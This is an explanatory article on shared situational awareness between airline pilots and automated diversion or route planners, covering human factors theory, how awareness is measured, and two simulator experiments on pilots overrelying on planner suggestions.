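# Shared situational awareness between AI assistants and flight crews

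## What it means for a crew and a machine to share situational awareness

Shared situational awareness between a flight crew and an AI assistant means that the two hold compatible and correct information on the matters both need to make a joint decision. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and each other, and researchers first applied it to all-human teams. They have since extended it to software that advises pilots, especially planners, which generate or rank routes and landing airports. Some planners use machine learning, while others use hand-written rules or ordinary optimisation. Most are research prototypes.

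An automated planner and the pilots each work from their own data and criteria. A discrepancy is any difference in what they treat as true, relevant or desirable, regardless of which is right. Often neither the planner nor the pilots detect it.

### Who holds what when a flight diverts

In an invented example, a flight from Lisbon is circling near Copenhagen when heavy snow closes the airport. The crew has to divert to another airport, called the alternate. A planner on the captain's tablet ranks Billund first, Hamburg second and Malmö third.

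No single person or system has all the information about a flight. The pilots can see the fuel reading and the weather radar, and they know about the sick passenger in row 14 and roughly how tired they are themselves. The planner has runway lengths, a performance model of the aircraft and the last weather it downloaded. The dispatcher, the airline employee on the ground who plans and follows flights and advises the crew, can see which of the airline's other aircraft are diverting and where the airline has mechanics. Air traffic control knows the traffic and the runway in use, and is usually the first to hear that an airport has stopped accepting diversions.

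Even on an uneventful day, pilots have to combine information from many sources. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, a NASA report (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), lists charts, notices, recorded airport broadcasts, aircraft logs, checklists and several cockpit displays. The basic weather report is the METAR, a coded observation that an airport issues every half hour or hour, with extra ones when conditions change sharply. It mainly gives wind, visibility, cloud, temperature and pressure at the time of observation, and it can be nearly an hour old when a crew reads it. Forecasts come in a separate report, the TAF. Notices called NOTAMs report airport conditions such as a closed runway, a landing aid out of service or a crane near the approach path. Traffic data come from ground radar and from the positions that aircraft broadcast.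 They show where other aircraft are, and much less reliably where they intend to land.

Pilots get much of this on an electronic flight bag, a tablet that replaces the paper charts and manuals they used to carry. It also runs performance calculations and can host a planner. Some tablets have a data link in flight, while others show only what they last loaded at the gate.

For decisions like this, many airlines, particularly in Europe, teach a routine called FOR-DEC, which the German Aerospace Center developed for Lufthansa in 1994. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decide, execute and check. The Copenhagen crew would first establish the facts (the destination shut, fuel for 70 more minutes, a sick passenger), then list the airports within reach and weigh the risks and benefits of each. They would then choose one, fly there, and keep checking whether the choice still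 holds. The hyphen marks a pause in which the pilots ask whether they have missed a fact or an option before anyone commits. Saying the facts aloud also gives the first officer a chance to correct the captain. However, the routine can delay an obvious action, and crews can run through it to justify a choice they have already made.

A planner's ranked list disrupts this routine because it gives the crew options that the software has already weighed. The crew doesn't see the facts behind the ranking unless the designers chose to show them. Mosier and colleagues divide such decisions into a front end, where the crew works out what is going on, and a back end, where it chooses a response. A ranked list helps with the back end, and the crew has to take on trust whatever it skips at the front end.

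### Perceiving, understanding, anticipating

The most widely cited account of situational awareness, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. First, a pilot perceives what matters in the situation, such as the latest METAR for Billund, which gives 600 metres of visibility in snow. Second, she understands what that means for her aims, in this case that 600 metres is just enough for the approach she can fly there. Third, she anticipates what comes next. The snow is drifting towards Billund, and in half an hour visibility may have dropped to 300 metres. Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) note in *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* that an error at a lower level can carry upwards. For example, a pilot who missed the METAR will forecast from the wrong starting point.

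A crew and a planner can therefore have the same raw observation, 600 metres, and still differ on the forecast. If the planner ranks airports using only current reports, it has no forecast to compare with the crew's.

Pilots use mental models to get from observation to forecast. A mental model is a working understanding of how something behaves that lets a person explain and predict it. Pilots have mental models of snow, their aircraft, particular airports and the planner. Situational awareness is about the situation at hand, and a pilot's general knowledge of how such situations go supplies default values where data are missing. This saves a lot of time, and it can also make an experienced pilot sure of something that nobody has reported. The machine's model consists of whatever its rules, equations or training data encode about aircraft, weather and crews.

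Endsley and Jones, quoted by Saner and colleagues, define shared awareness as the degree to which team members have the same awareness of the things they both need to know. This excludes information that only one of them needs. For example, the dispatcher has no use for the flap setting, and the first officer can land without knowing how many hotel rooms Billund has.

Team awareness is a related but different concept, meaning that every member has the information their own job requires. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review for the United States military, concludes that having information somewhere in the team is not enough if the person who needs it lacks it. For example, a dispatcher's knowledge that Billund is full does not help the crew until the dispatcher passes it on.

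### Why agreement proves nothing by itself

Jones and Endsley distinguished five possible outcomes when a researcher checks two people's answers against the truth, and the same five apply to a crew and a planner. Suppose snow clearance has in fact closed Billund's runway until 18:00.

| The crew's belief | The planner's data | State of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Closed until 18:00 | Closed until 18:00 | Both right |
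| Closed until 18:00 | Open | Only the crew right |
| Open | Closed until 18:00 | Only the planner right |
| Open | Open | Both wrong in the same way |
| Closed all night | Open | Both wrong in different ways |

Comparing the crew's information with the planner's shows every difference between them. It cannot distinguish the case where both include the closure from the case where both lack it, because the entries match either way. Formal methods that compute the difference between the machine's model and the pilot's have the same limit.

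A crew and a planner can easily make the same error if they rely on the same data. A pilot who wants to check the planner may open the weather page on the same tablet. If both use a download from half an hour ago, the page will match the planner even if the weather has since changed, and the crew will become more confident without any new evidence. A controller's report or a new broadcast from the airport would provide an independent check.

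Saner and colleagues give an example of a situation with seven true facts. One person reports seven things, five true and two false. Another reports five, four true and one false. Their accounts overlap on four items, but one of those is a false belief, so they correctly share only three of the seven facts. One true fact is missing from both accounts.

Jones and Endsley would count a false belief held by both crew and machine as shared but inaccurate awareness. Saner and colleagues would not call it shared awareness at all. Their definition is better for a cockpit, because agreement is of no use to a crew and a planner that both treat a closed runway as open. However, applying it requires knowing the true situation. An instructor knows this in a training exercise, but nobody does in flight, where the crew learns that the runway is closed when someone tells them or when they get there.

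### Where discrepancies come from

The simplest cause of a mismatch between crew and machine is that their data differ in source or age. For example, the planner has Billund's 16:20 METAR, which gives a visibility of two kilometres, but the first officer has just heard the 16:50 METAR over the radio, and visibility is down to 500 metres. Neither has misread the data, and a time stamp beside the planner's ranking would show the crew that it is based on the older report.

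Sometimes the machine does not model a factor at all. Suppose the only firm that handles aircraft of this size at Billund has sent its staff home because of the snow, so the passengers would sit on the apron until morning. The planner still ranks Billund first, because its designers included runways, weather and distances but not ground staff. A missing factor does not affect the score, so asking the software to explain its ranking will not help much, and the crew has to think of the factor unprompted.

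Qantas Flight 32 is a real case of software that could handle individual faults but not assess the situation as a whole, though the software was ordinary alerting logic and not a planner. In November 2010, an engine of the Airbus A380 failed shortly after take-off from Singapore, and the debris damaged many other systems. As Mosier and colleagues recount, the crew spent more than 90 minutes responding to a stream of alerts, which often directed them to repeat actions while a fuel leak put the aircraft further out of balance. The pilots eventually set the list of failures aside, asked what still worked, and used that to find a way to land.

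The crew and the planner can also have the same facts but weigh them differently. For example, the planner might score each airport from 0 to 1 on flying time and on runway margin, then add the two scores with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Billund gets 0.9 for flying time and 0.5 for runway margin, and Hamburg gets 0.6 and 0.9.

- Billund: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
- Hamburg: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

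With snow on the ground, the captain cares more about the runway than about time. If the weights are swapped, Hamburg scores higher, 0.81 to 0.62. Because the facts are not in dispute, a new weather report won't settle the disagreement.

Shared awareness can also fail because one party has a wrong idea of the other's aims or state. The passenger in row 14 has symptoms of a stroke, and the captain now wants an airport close to a suitable hospital. The cabin crew and the dispatcher know this, but nobody has entered it in the planner, which is still ranking airports for a routine diversion. Two pilots deal with this sort of gap by talking. *State-of-Science*, a 2017 review by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, describes a model of team awareness in which Shu and Furuta call the result mutual awareness, meaning that each person understands what the other is doing, believes and intends. A planner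 depends on an input field or a rule for guessing the crew's aims and state, and either can be out of date.

The crew can be just as wrong about how the machine behaves. Suppose the planner's list has room for only three airports and Bremen ranks fourth. The captain sees that Bremen is missing and concludes that the planner ruled it out as unsuitable. The captain's mental model of the planner is wrong, even though the output is correct.

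Real discrepancies will often have more than one of these origins. Distinguishing them is still useful because they need different remedies. A time stamp won't fix a badly chosen weight, and if nobody has entered a stroke patient into the system, even an excellent explanation of the weights won't supply that information.

A discrepancy does most of its harm through overreliance, which means following a machine's output when it should have been rejected or checked. Mosier and colleagues describe an experiment, published by Sarter and Schroeder in 2001, in which pilots in a simulator ran into icing. One kind of display showed where ice had built up, and another gave commands for dealing with it. Both improved performance when they were correct. When they were wrong, performance suffered more among pilots given commands than among those given status information, who still had to work out the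 remedy and so had a chance to notice that something did not fit. The aids were not AI in today's sense, and the size of the effect may not transfer to a modern planner, though the mechanism plausibly does.

Evidence from airlines already using AI is weaker. In *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Aviation Industry*, Sarikaya, Ziakkas and Altunok (2026) studied Turkish Airlines, where AI supports dispatch planning, crew rosters and maintenance under human oversight. They report that dispatchers now have to interpret and cross-check the software's plans, where they once confirmed a procedure. Staff from different cultural backgrounds may interpret the same output differently. In more hierarchical settings, people may treat it as an extension of the company's authority and accept it uncritically, while people sceptical of automation may reject good advice. People can also hold back from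 challenging an AI-informed decision when it is unclear who is responsible for it. The study is qualitative, two of its three authors work for the airline, and it did not measure anyone's awareness against a benchmark. It describes conditions in which overreliance could grow but does not show how often this happens.

### The dispute over the concept

Some human factors researchers, including Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon, dispute that awareness is something two parties have in common. They attribute it to the whole system of people and devices. *Distributed Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) illustrates this with a fire crew. A handheld gas analyser detects fumes, compares the level with a threshold and displays a warning. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter, sees a risk to himself and pauses in a doorway. The incident commander sees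 only the pause, concludes that the crew is in danger and orders everyone back to the vehicles. The system works even though the three hold quite different information. On this account, the parties need compatible knowledge, and pressing them to share more could direct their attention to the wrong parts of the task.

The account is good at explaining accidents in which the machine loses information first. *State-of-Science* gives the example of Air France Flight 447, where ice blocked the three tubes that measure airspeed. The automation no longer had a valid speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not understand why, and they did not realize that the aircraft had stalled and was falling. An analysis limited to the pilots' awareness would leave out the automation's earlier loss of airspeed data.

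Endsley's strongest argument is that somebody has to decide. Knowledge may be spread across a tablet, a dispatcher's desk and a control tower, but the aircraft won't divert until enough of it reaches the captain. Her approach also gives designers a definite method: list what each person must know for each decision, then test whether they know it. In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), she replied that her critics' objections rest on misreadings of her model. Part of the disagreement does disappear on closer reading, because the definition of shared awareness only ever covered what both parties need to know. The firefighter and his commander need little of the same information.

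The harder objection concerns the ground truth against which awareness is measured. Stanton and colleagues point to evidence that experts work better with a sparse picture of a situation, which doesn't match any list of facts well. A test that scores pilots against such a list may therefore mark down the best ones. This is a fair criticism of the measurement, but a weaker one of the idea that a crew should know facts such as whether the runway is open.

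The distributed account also has a weakness, because the crew's picture and the planner's can seem "compatible" for an hour and turn out not to be when a decision has to be made. For example, both may select Billund when only one of them allows for the closure. Someone has to compare the two pictures on that point to find the mismatch, which reintroduces a shared requirement.

A more basic objection is that software has no awareness to share. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a post in an online forum for researchers on human-AI-robot teams, sets out both positions. Sceptics hold that autonomous systems are tools because they lack robust mental models and have little self-awareness. Their opponents reply that search-and-rescue teams pair people with dogs, which also lack human cognition. This comparison is weak for a planner that sorts airports by a fixed formula, because a dog perceives the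 scene for itself and has trained with its handler.

Stanton and colleagues claimed more modestly in the 2006 paper that devices have awareness at least in the sense that they hold relevant information. That sense is enough for a diversion, because an old METAR in the planner makes the ranking unreliable whether or not the software is truly aware.

The sceptics still have a point about who notices misunderstandings. A first officer who senses that the captain has misunderstood something can speak up, but a planner does so only if its designers gave it a way to detect the misunderstanding. Otherwise, the crew has to notice it. Endsley has moved towards treating machines as partners. In her later paper *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, she expects a growing need for shared awareness between people and AI teammates, and she distinguishes awareness of the task, of the agents and of the teamwork. The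 European levels of AI assistance also include one for human-AI teaming.

A usable definition of shared situational awareness for a cockpit can combine three ideas: covering only what crew and machine both need to know, from Endsley; correctness, from Saner and colleagues; and compatibility, from the distributed account. If the definition is worded in terms of holding information, we can use it without deciding whether a machine can be aware.

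### How researchers measure it

In 2000, the American research organisation CNA found no generally accepted objective way to measure the situational awareness of a person or a group. Each of the several methods in use misses something that matters when one party is a planner.

One way to measure situational awareness is to freeze a simulation without warning and ask the crew questions such as "What is the visibility at Billund?", "Is that enough for your approach?" and "What will it be when you arrive?" Researchers compare the answers with the simulator's true state and, for shared awareness, with each other. The standard version is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), and Saner and colleagues cite validation work in aviation, air traffic control, power plants and military operations. For the planner, researchers can read the values stored at the moment of the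 freeze.

Researchers cannot freeze a real flight to ask questions, and the questions cover only what they thought of beforehand. The questions also test memory, so a pilot who doesn't memorize a figure because she can look it up on the tablet in a second may score badly even if she flies well.

Scores for shared awareness come out too high if people lose marks for what they leave out but not for false things they add. Saner and colleagues corrected for both kinds of error in a study of 17 trainees at a United States military rescue exercise, which ran five scenarios over three days. They expected pairs close to the organisation's central hub to share more awareness, but found the reverse. Such a small study of a rescue exercise is weak evidence for any claim about cockpits, but it is a reason not to assume that the best-connected members of a team share the most awareness.

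In self-rating, pilots say how well they understood the situation. This is cheaper and works after real flights, but it measures their confidence. A crew that never heard about the runway closure has no reason to rate itself low, and may rate itself even higher if the planner agreed with it throughout. The rating still has some value alongside an objective score, because comparing the two can reveal crews that firmly believe a poor picture of the situation, which is the dangerous combination.

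Researchers can also infer awareness from what people do. CNA designed an online game in which team members had to share information to do well, so that their recorded decisions would indicate how much awareness they shared. Stanton's group observed operations-room simulators for a Royal Navy frigate and recorded speech, gestures and written notes. From these, the group drew networks of who communicated with whom and what information each task required. Such networks show where information is held and where it goes, but not whether the person who received it understood it.

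Inferring awareness from behaviour can also be circular. If the only evidence that a crew lost awareness is that it acted wrongly, lost awareness cannot explain the action. With a good planner on board, the more likely error is to assume that a crew was aware because it acted correctly. According to an older account in *State-of-Science*, automated flight can go well even when the pilot has minimal awareness. If the planner's first choice of airport is sound, a crew that accepts it unread will land at the same airport and get the same score as a crew that checks it against the latest weather.

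## The Flight Planning Testbed: how an early suggestion changed pilots' reading of the weather

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested whether pilots would catch a planner's bad suggestion. They had 30 airline pilots reroute simulated flights around thunderstorms with the Flight Planning Testbed, a research tool whose planner was an optimisation program with fixed criteria and no machine learning. Smith, McCoy and colleagues give a longer account of the same experiment for NASA in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*. In their summary, they report as the main result that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route, a ratio based on four pilots compared with one.

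### What the planner knew and what it left out

According to Smith, Layton and McCoy in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, the designers started from a study of five airline crews in a simulator and intended the testbed for dispatchers as well as pilots. For the experiment, it ran on a Macintosh with two colour monitors.

The left-hand monitor showed a map of the continental United States with the aircraft's position and its possible routes. Pilots could overlay fronts, clouds, winds and radar returns, which gave each storm's intensity, movement and height. They could also display the jet routes, the high-altitude airways between navigation points. The map could show either current weather or the forecast for one hour ahead, and some pilots lost track of which one was on the screen.

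The right-hand monitor worked like a spreadsheet. It broke a route into segments and listed the arrival time and remaining fuel for each, with a one-word summary of the worst turbulence. Clicking on the word brought up the pilot reports it was based on. At the bottom, the pilot could compare up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance.

For any route, the planner calculated the altitudes that would burn the least fuel in the winds along the way. In two of the three versions, it could also search the jet routes for the shortest path that kept turbulence and precipitation within set limits. The planner treated the forecast as certain, so a route that narrowly missed a predicted storm met the limits just as a route far from the storm did. Pilots know that a storm can grow or drift from its predicted position, and many want a wider margin.

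The planner did not represent this doubt. Pilots also could not enter a latest arrival time or a connection that passengers had to catch, though the designers thought such limits would be easy to add. The planner kept to the jet routes, whereas real crews can normally ask controllers for a direct course. It also left out other traffic, an omission that was central to a 2024 experiment on diversions.

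### When each version made its suggestion

In the sketching-only version, the pilot clicked on one navigation point after another until the route reached the destination. The computer filled in altitudes, times and fuel, but never proposed a route.

The on-request version kept the sketching tool and added the route search. The pilot set the maximum turbulence and precipitation he would tolerate, confirmed the destination and asked for a route. He saw a suggestion only after asking, and it depended on the limits he had set.

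The automatic version showed a suggested route on the map as soon as the case opened, before the pilot had looked at any weather. The computer had searched for this route using its default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The experimenter explained this and said the pilot could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop his own. The pilot could still use the sketching tool and the route search. These pilots therefore knew the planner's criteria, unlike many users of ranked lists. But the experimenter's explanation did not include the fact that the planner treated the forecast as certain.

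### Thirty pilots and four flights

The pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version. Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training. After the training, every pilot worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud as he worked. The testbed logged every action for later analysis or replay, as Layton, Smith and colleagues (1992) explain in *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning*.

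*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) reports the identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) draws on both groups.

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route, whether or not it had been suggested to them. For the second and fourth flights, it counts everyone whose route passed the storm on the same side as the computer's.

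| Flight | Computer's route | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | North, reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | North, the efficient side | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | North, shorter but less cautious | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### The gap between two storms

On the third flight, the aircraft is two minutes out of Cheyenne, bound for San Antonio, and thunderstorms are scattered over a large area ahead. Their tops range from 28,000 to 43,000 feet. The aircraft cannot climb above 33,000 feet, and one of the tallest storms is directly in its path. The forecast shows the storms moving north and slightly east, and merging.

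If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the planner proposed a route to the west. With the default limits, which allowed neither, it proposed a route to the east that ran between two large, severe storms and passed very close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and the two could well have merged with the aircraft between them. The eastern route still met the planner's criteria better, because the forecast showed the gap staying open. The researchers had picked the case for this reason, using real weather data from the National Center for Atmospheric Research.

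One pilot in the sketching-only group chose the eastern route, against three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this split. A two-sided Fisher exact test comparing the automatic group (four of ten) with the sketching-only group (one of ten) gives p ≈ 0.30, so if the versions made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about three times in ten. The ratio alone is weak evidence, and what the pilots said and did before choosing is more informative.

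The four had not simply pressed "accept". Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on both sides of the weather, compared with five in the sketching-only group and three in the on-request group, a statistically significant difference. Pilot A9, from the automatic group, compared the suggested route with the original on time, fuel and turbulence before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route, but the forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over its last third, so he took the computer's route instead. In the debriefing he said that he would prefer the western one.

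Several others in the automatic group did much the same. They rejected the western route on turbulence alone, saw no third option and fell back on the suggestion they already had, without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved. A pilot in the on-request group, C8, also met moderate turbulence on his western route. He raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it, spent a long time studying how the weather was developing, and then flew west.

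These four pilots showed overreliance, but Layton and colleagues object that the word is too shallow to explain anything. The pilots did generate and evaluate an alternative route. Their mistake was testing it strictly while hardly testing the computer's. A designer who knows only that users "overrelied" can't tell which part of the screen to change.

Drawing the route by hand did not always prevent a poor choice. S6, the one sketching-only pilot who flew east, took whichever leg looked clearest of nearby storms at each navigation point and never compared east with west as a whole. He was also looking at the forecast map, even though he would pass the area just south of Pueblo, Colorado, early in the flight. The forecast showed storms there that the current map did not. He too said afterwards that west was clearly better.

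### The same radar picture, a different forecast

The stronger evidence comes from the first flight, on which nobody made a serious mistake. A solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went around the northern end, but they left different amounts of room. Nine of the ten pilots in each group that could get a suggestion took the computer's route, which passed close to the forecast storm. Two of the sketching-only pilots chose that route, and six stayed farther north. Layton and colleagues put the probability of such a difference arising by chance below 0.004.

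The groups had looked at much the same weather, and nine or ten pilots in each had called up the radar picture. In Endsley's terms, they perceived the same storm but differed at the third level, anticipation.

The protocols show where this happened. At DPR, a navigation point partway along the northern detour, a pilot has to decide whether to turn south-east towards the destination or keep going past the storm. The sketching-only pilots had to choose the next leg to complete a route, so they zoomed in and could see how close the shorter leg ran to the forecast storm. That prompted them to wonder about the forecast. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

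Of the 20 pilots with the other two versions, 18 never examined that choice closely. They judged the finished route on the national map, where it looked comfortably clear of the weather. Half of the automatic group never displayed the jet routes. One pilot in the on-request group, C4, asked for a route, checked its time and fuel, and selected it without mentioning the forecast's reliability. C3 had already decided from the radar that he wanted to go north, and was satisfied that the computer's route was about what he had in mind, so he didn't examine its margin from the weather.

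So the suggestion had removed the step at which pilots thought about uncertainty. The researchers had predicted in general terms that suggestions might make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had not foreseen that it would happen on this flight. They admit that they had overlooked the uncertainty much as the automatic group did.

The 1997 paper concludes from both the pilot and dispatcher data that a recommendation early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can influence how that person assesses the situation, as well as how he or she judges the alternatives. The pilot data support the first half of this conclusion well, but they are less clear on whether it matters that the recommendation comes early. Pilots who had to ask for a suggestion behaved almost exactly like pilots who found one waiting, on the first flight (nine and nine) and on the third (three and four),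 and some of them asked after only a brief look at the weather. No version tested timing directly by holding the suggestion back until the pilot had formed a view of the storms. The experiment's clearest comparison is between pilots who built a route and pilots who were given one.

### Where the suggestions helped

On the second flight, from Oakland to Joliet, the pilots could pass a line of storms on either side at nearly the same distance. The southern storm looked smaller, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching-only pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3 per cent more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. With the on-request version only one pilot went south, and with the automatic version none did.

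The suggestion led most of the on-request pilots to the efficient side of the storm, whether or not they knew why it was efficient. Nine of the ten flew north, but only three looked at the wind display.

Searching for a route by hand was also laborious. On the flight to San Antonio, two of the pilots who could only sketch routes made six attempts each before settling on one. Another went round the eastern edge of the weather, using 24 per cent more fuel than the sensible western route needed. Even on the first flight, two sketching-only pilots left the original route later than they should have and wasted some fuel.

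The fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had a single storm near Dallas drifting north-east. Passing south of it took three minutes longer than passing north and used about 2 per cent more fuel, but kept the aircraft out of the storm's way, in line with the pilots' usual rule of staying upwind. Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference too small to mean much. A third of all the pilots thought the southern route worth the extra fuel. The two sides weighed the same risk differently, and neither was wrong. Smith and colleagues took this as a reason to let pilots draw their own routes whatever the computer proposes.

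The pilots themselves liked the testbed, in all its versions. One compared it to "delegating responsibility", which was meant as praise.

### How far a desk exercise carries

The testbed was a part-task simulation, which reproduces only one piece of a job. Each pilot worked at a computer with no aircraft to fly and no first officer to question his choice. In an airliner, a second pilot might have spotted the narrow gap, or the workload might have left nobody time to look. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

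All the evidence on bad advice comes from a single flight, and the fixed order of the flights may have influenced the result. By the time the automatic group saw the eastern route, the computer had already given them two sound suggestions. Some of their readiness to rely on the third may have come from trust they had developed an hour earlier. Giving half the pilots a different order would have shown whether this mattered.

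The software is also more than 30 years old. A planner built now could use probabilistic forecasts to avoid the gap between the storms, but it would still miss any factor its own designers had left out. The pilots' tendency to check a finished route less closely than one they are building also does not depend on the program's age.

### Brittleness and what the researchers proposed

Engineers call a system brittle if it works well in the situations its designers foresaw and fails badly in others. Smith, McCoy and Layton name four causes of brittleness. The designers may be unable to anticipate every scenario. They may knowingly simplify the task to save money or time, or because the technology allows nothing better. They may misjudge how their own system will behave, or they may make a programming mistake. The testbed's treatment of forecasts fits the second cause best, since the researchers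 knew about it and chose a flight that would expose it.

The usual protection is to keep a person "in the loop" who applies their own expertise and makes the final decision. All three versions did this, and up to four in ten pilots still chose the poor route. The protection depends on the person's independent assessment of the situation, which a suggestion can weaken. Withholding suggestions doesn't solve the problem, because some pilots wasted a lot of fuel without them.

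Layton and colleagues therefore looked for designs in which the computer searches for routes but the pilot still has to look at the weather. One proposal is to show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose between them. On the San Antonio flight, the pilot would have seen the western route from the start, and comparing it with the eastern one might have led them to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Another proposal is a map that dims every jet route with more than light turbulence, so the pilot still builds the route but has fewer segments to choose from. They also suggest a warning when a route runs too close to a developing storm, or a planner that doesn't offer such routes. Some pilots mixed up the two weather maps, so the display should make it impossible to overlook whether it shows current or forecast weather. The crew and a dispatcher could also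 review each other's routes.

The experiment tested none of these proposals. The researchers warned that, under the first, pilots may fix on the two or three routes in front of them and miss a better one that the computer never found. Rayo, Smith and colleagues were still discussing how to design for this problem in *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* in 2017, and by then more powerful decision aids were spreading through aviation, ground transport, energy and finance.

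## The Hanover diversion: traffic that the assistant did not model

An airline pilot who had to divert from Hamburg landed at an airport along the route instead of at Hanover, the planned alternate. The pilot reasoned that if half of Hamburg's traffic also went to Hanover, controllers might keep arriving aircraft circling, and the flight could run down to minimum fuel with nowhere else to go. *Resilience Through Appropriation* (Zhang, Storath and colleagues, 2023) includes this account, which comes from interviews with eight pilots.

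*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested such a diversion in a simulator with 32 professional pilots. Their diversion assistant had no data on other aircraft, and two of its four versions recommended Hanover. Of the eight pilots whose version gave only recommendations, six chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had a plain table of airports. The planner in the 1990s experiments included the storms but treated their forecast as certain, whereas this assistant left out traffic, the decisive factor.

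### Four versions of one assistant

The assistant ran on a tablet next to a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320. Every version had a map and a table of surrounding airports, with runway and weather data, flying time and fuel remaining on arrival. Tapping an airport showed its raw weather reports and notices. The versions differed in what the software added to the table and in whether pilots could use it before anything went wrong.

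| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Plain table |
| Recommendations | Not available | Ranked table with up to three recommended airports and coloured marks |
| Continuous support | Table with coloured marks | Table with marks adjusted to the emergency, no ranking |
| Both | Table with coloured marks | Ranked table with up to three recommended airports and coloured marks |

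A yellow mark meant that an airport barely met a criterion, and a red mark meant that it failed. The criteria depended on the emergency. For example, a 16-knot crosswind might go unmarked in normal flight but get a mark after an engine failure, when it could be critical.

Ranking the airports is recommendation-centric support, because the main output is a proposed decision. Continuous support marks possible constraints throughout the flight and leaves the choice to the crew. The researchers expected recommendations to make pilots reason backward, starting from the recommended airport and checking whether the facts support it. With continuous support, they expected pilots to reason forward from the facts to an airport, as the FOR-DEC routine prescribes. They predicted that this would reduce overreliance but slow pilots down.

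The pilots came from four German airlines. Thirty were first officers and two were captains. Their median experience was 2,500 flying hours, and ten had never flown a diversion. Eight pilots used each version. Each worked alone, thinking aloud, through three emergencies in a fixed order: an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, a passenger's heart attack on the way from Tenerife to Munich, and the closure of Hamburg. They had to announce an airport but did not have to fly there.

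### How the assistant scored an airport

The recommendations came from a scoring function that the researchers had tuned by hand, without machine learning. Like the invented planner that ranked Billund above Hamburg, it added up weighted subscores, one for each criterion. Each subscore was a piecewise linear function, meaning that its graph was made of straight segments. The slope was steeper below the requirement than above it, so falling short lowered the subscore more than exceeding the requirement by the same amount raised it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an airport should leave the crew at least 30 minutes of fuel. Each minute above that adds 0.01 to the subscore, and each minute below subtracts 0.05. An airport with 40 minutes then gets +0.10, and one with 20 minutes gets −0.50. An airport that narrowly fails one requirement can therefore rank below another that is mediocre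 on everything.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the formula has so many criteria that pilots would find an airport's high score about as hard to explain as one from a neural network. That is fair for a pilot in an emergency, but an engineer at a desk could read the formula and see that it has no term for traffic. Hanover's score was therefore the same however many aircraft were heading there.

### Hamburg closes

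On the third flight, from Sharm El Sheikh to Hamburg, a message appeared about an hour before landing. A power outage had closed Hamburg completely for at least the next few hours. Where the assistant gave recommendations, it put Hanover first. Hanover is the usual alternate for Hamburg, and passengers can easily travel on from there by land.

Four other pilots had discussed the scenario beforehand in a focus group. Without prompting, they mentioned the traffic that would build up in Hanover, and they named Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig as good choices. The researchers then gave these airports slightly unfavourable but workable weather to make Hanover more tempting.

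The researchers also told all the participants that the AI considered only what was in the table, and encouraged them to think beyond it. They were testing whether pilots would think of the traffic at all. If a pilot planned to ask air traffic control about Hanover, or expected the traffic there to be manageable, the researchers replied that Hanover was already running out of capacity.

| Airport chosen | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
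|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanover, without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Düsseldorf | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cologne | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Frankfurt | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pilots with recommendations alone were six times as likely as baseline pilots to choose Hanover in this way (95 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 39.18). Pilots with continuous support were four times as likely (0.56 to 28.40), and pilots with both were three times as likely (0.39 to 23.07). The intervals are wide because the groups are small and only one baseline pilot made this choice. All three intervals include a ratio of 1, which would mean no effect.

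The researchers also compared each version with the baseline using a Fisher exact test, which is suited to small counts. They used a one-sided version, so they tested only for an increase. Only recommendations reached significance (p = 0.02; the other two had p = 0.14 and 0.28). The interval and the test can disagree about recommendations because the interval uses an approximation that works poorly with so few pilots. A two-sided test for recommendations gives p ≈ 0.04. A standard correction for three comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.017, which even the one-sided result narrowly misses.

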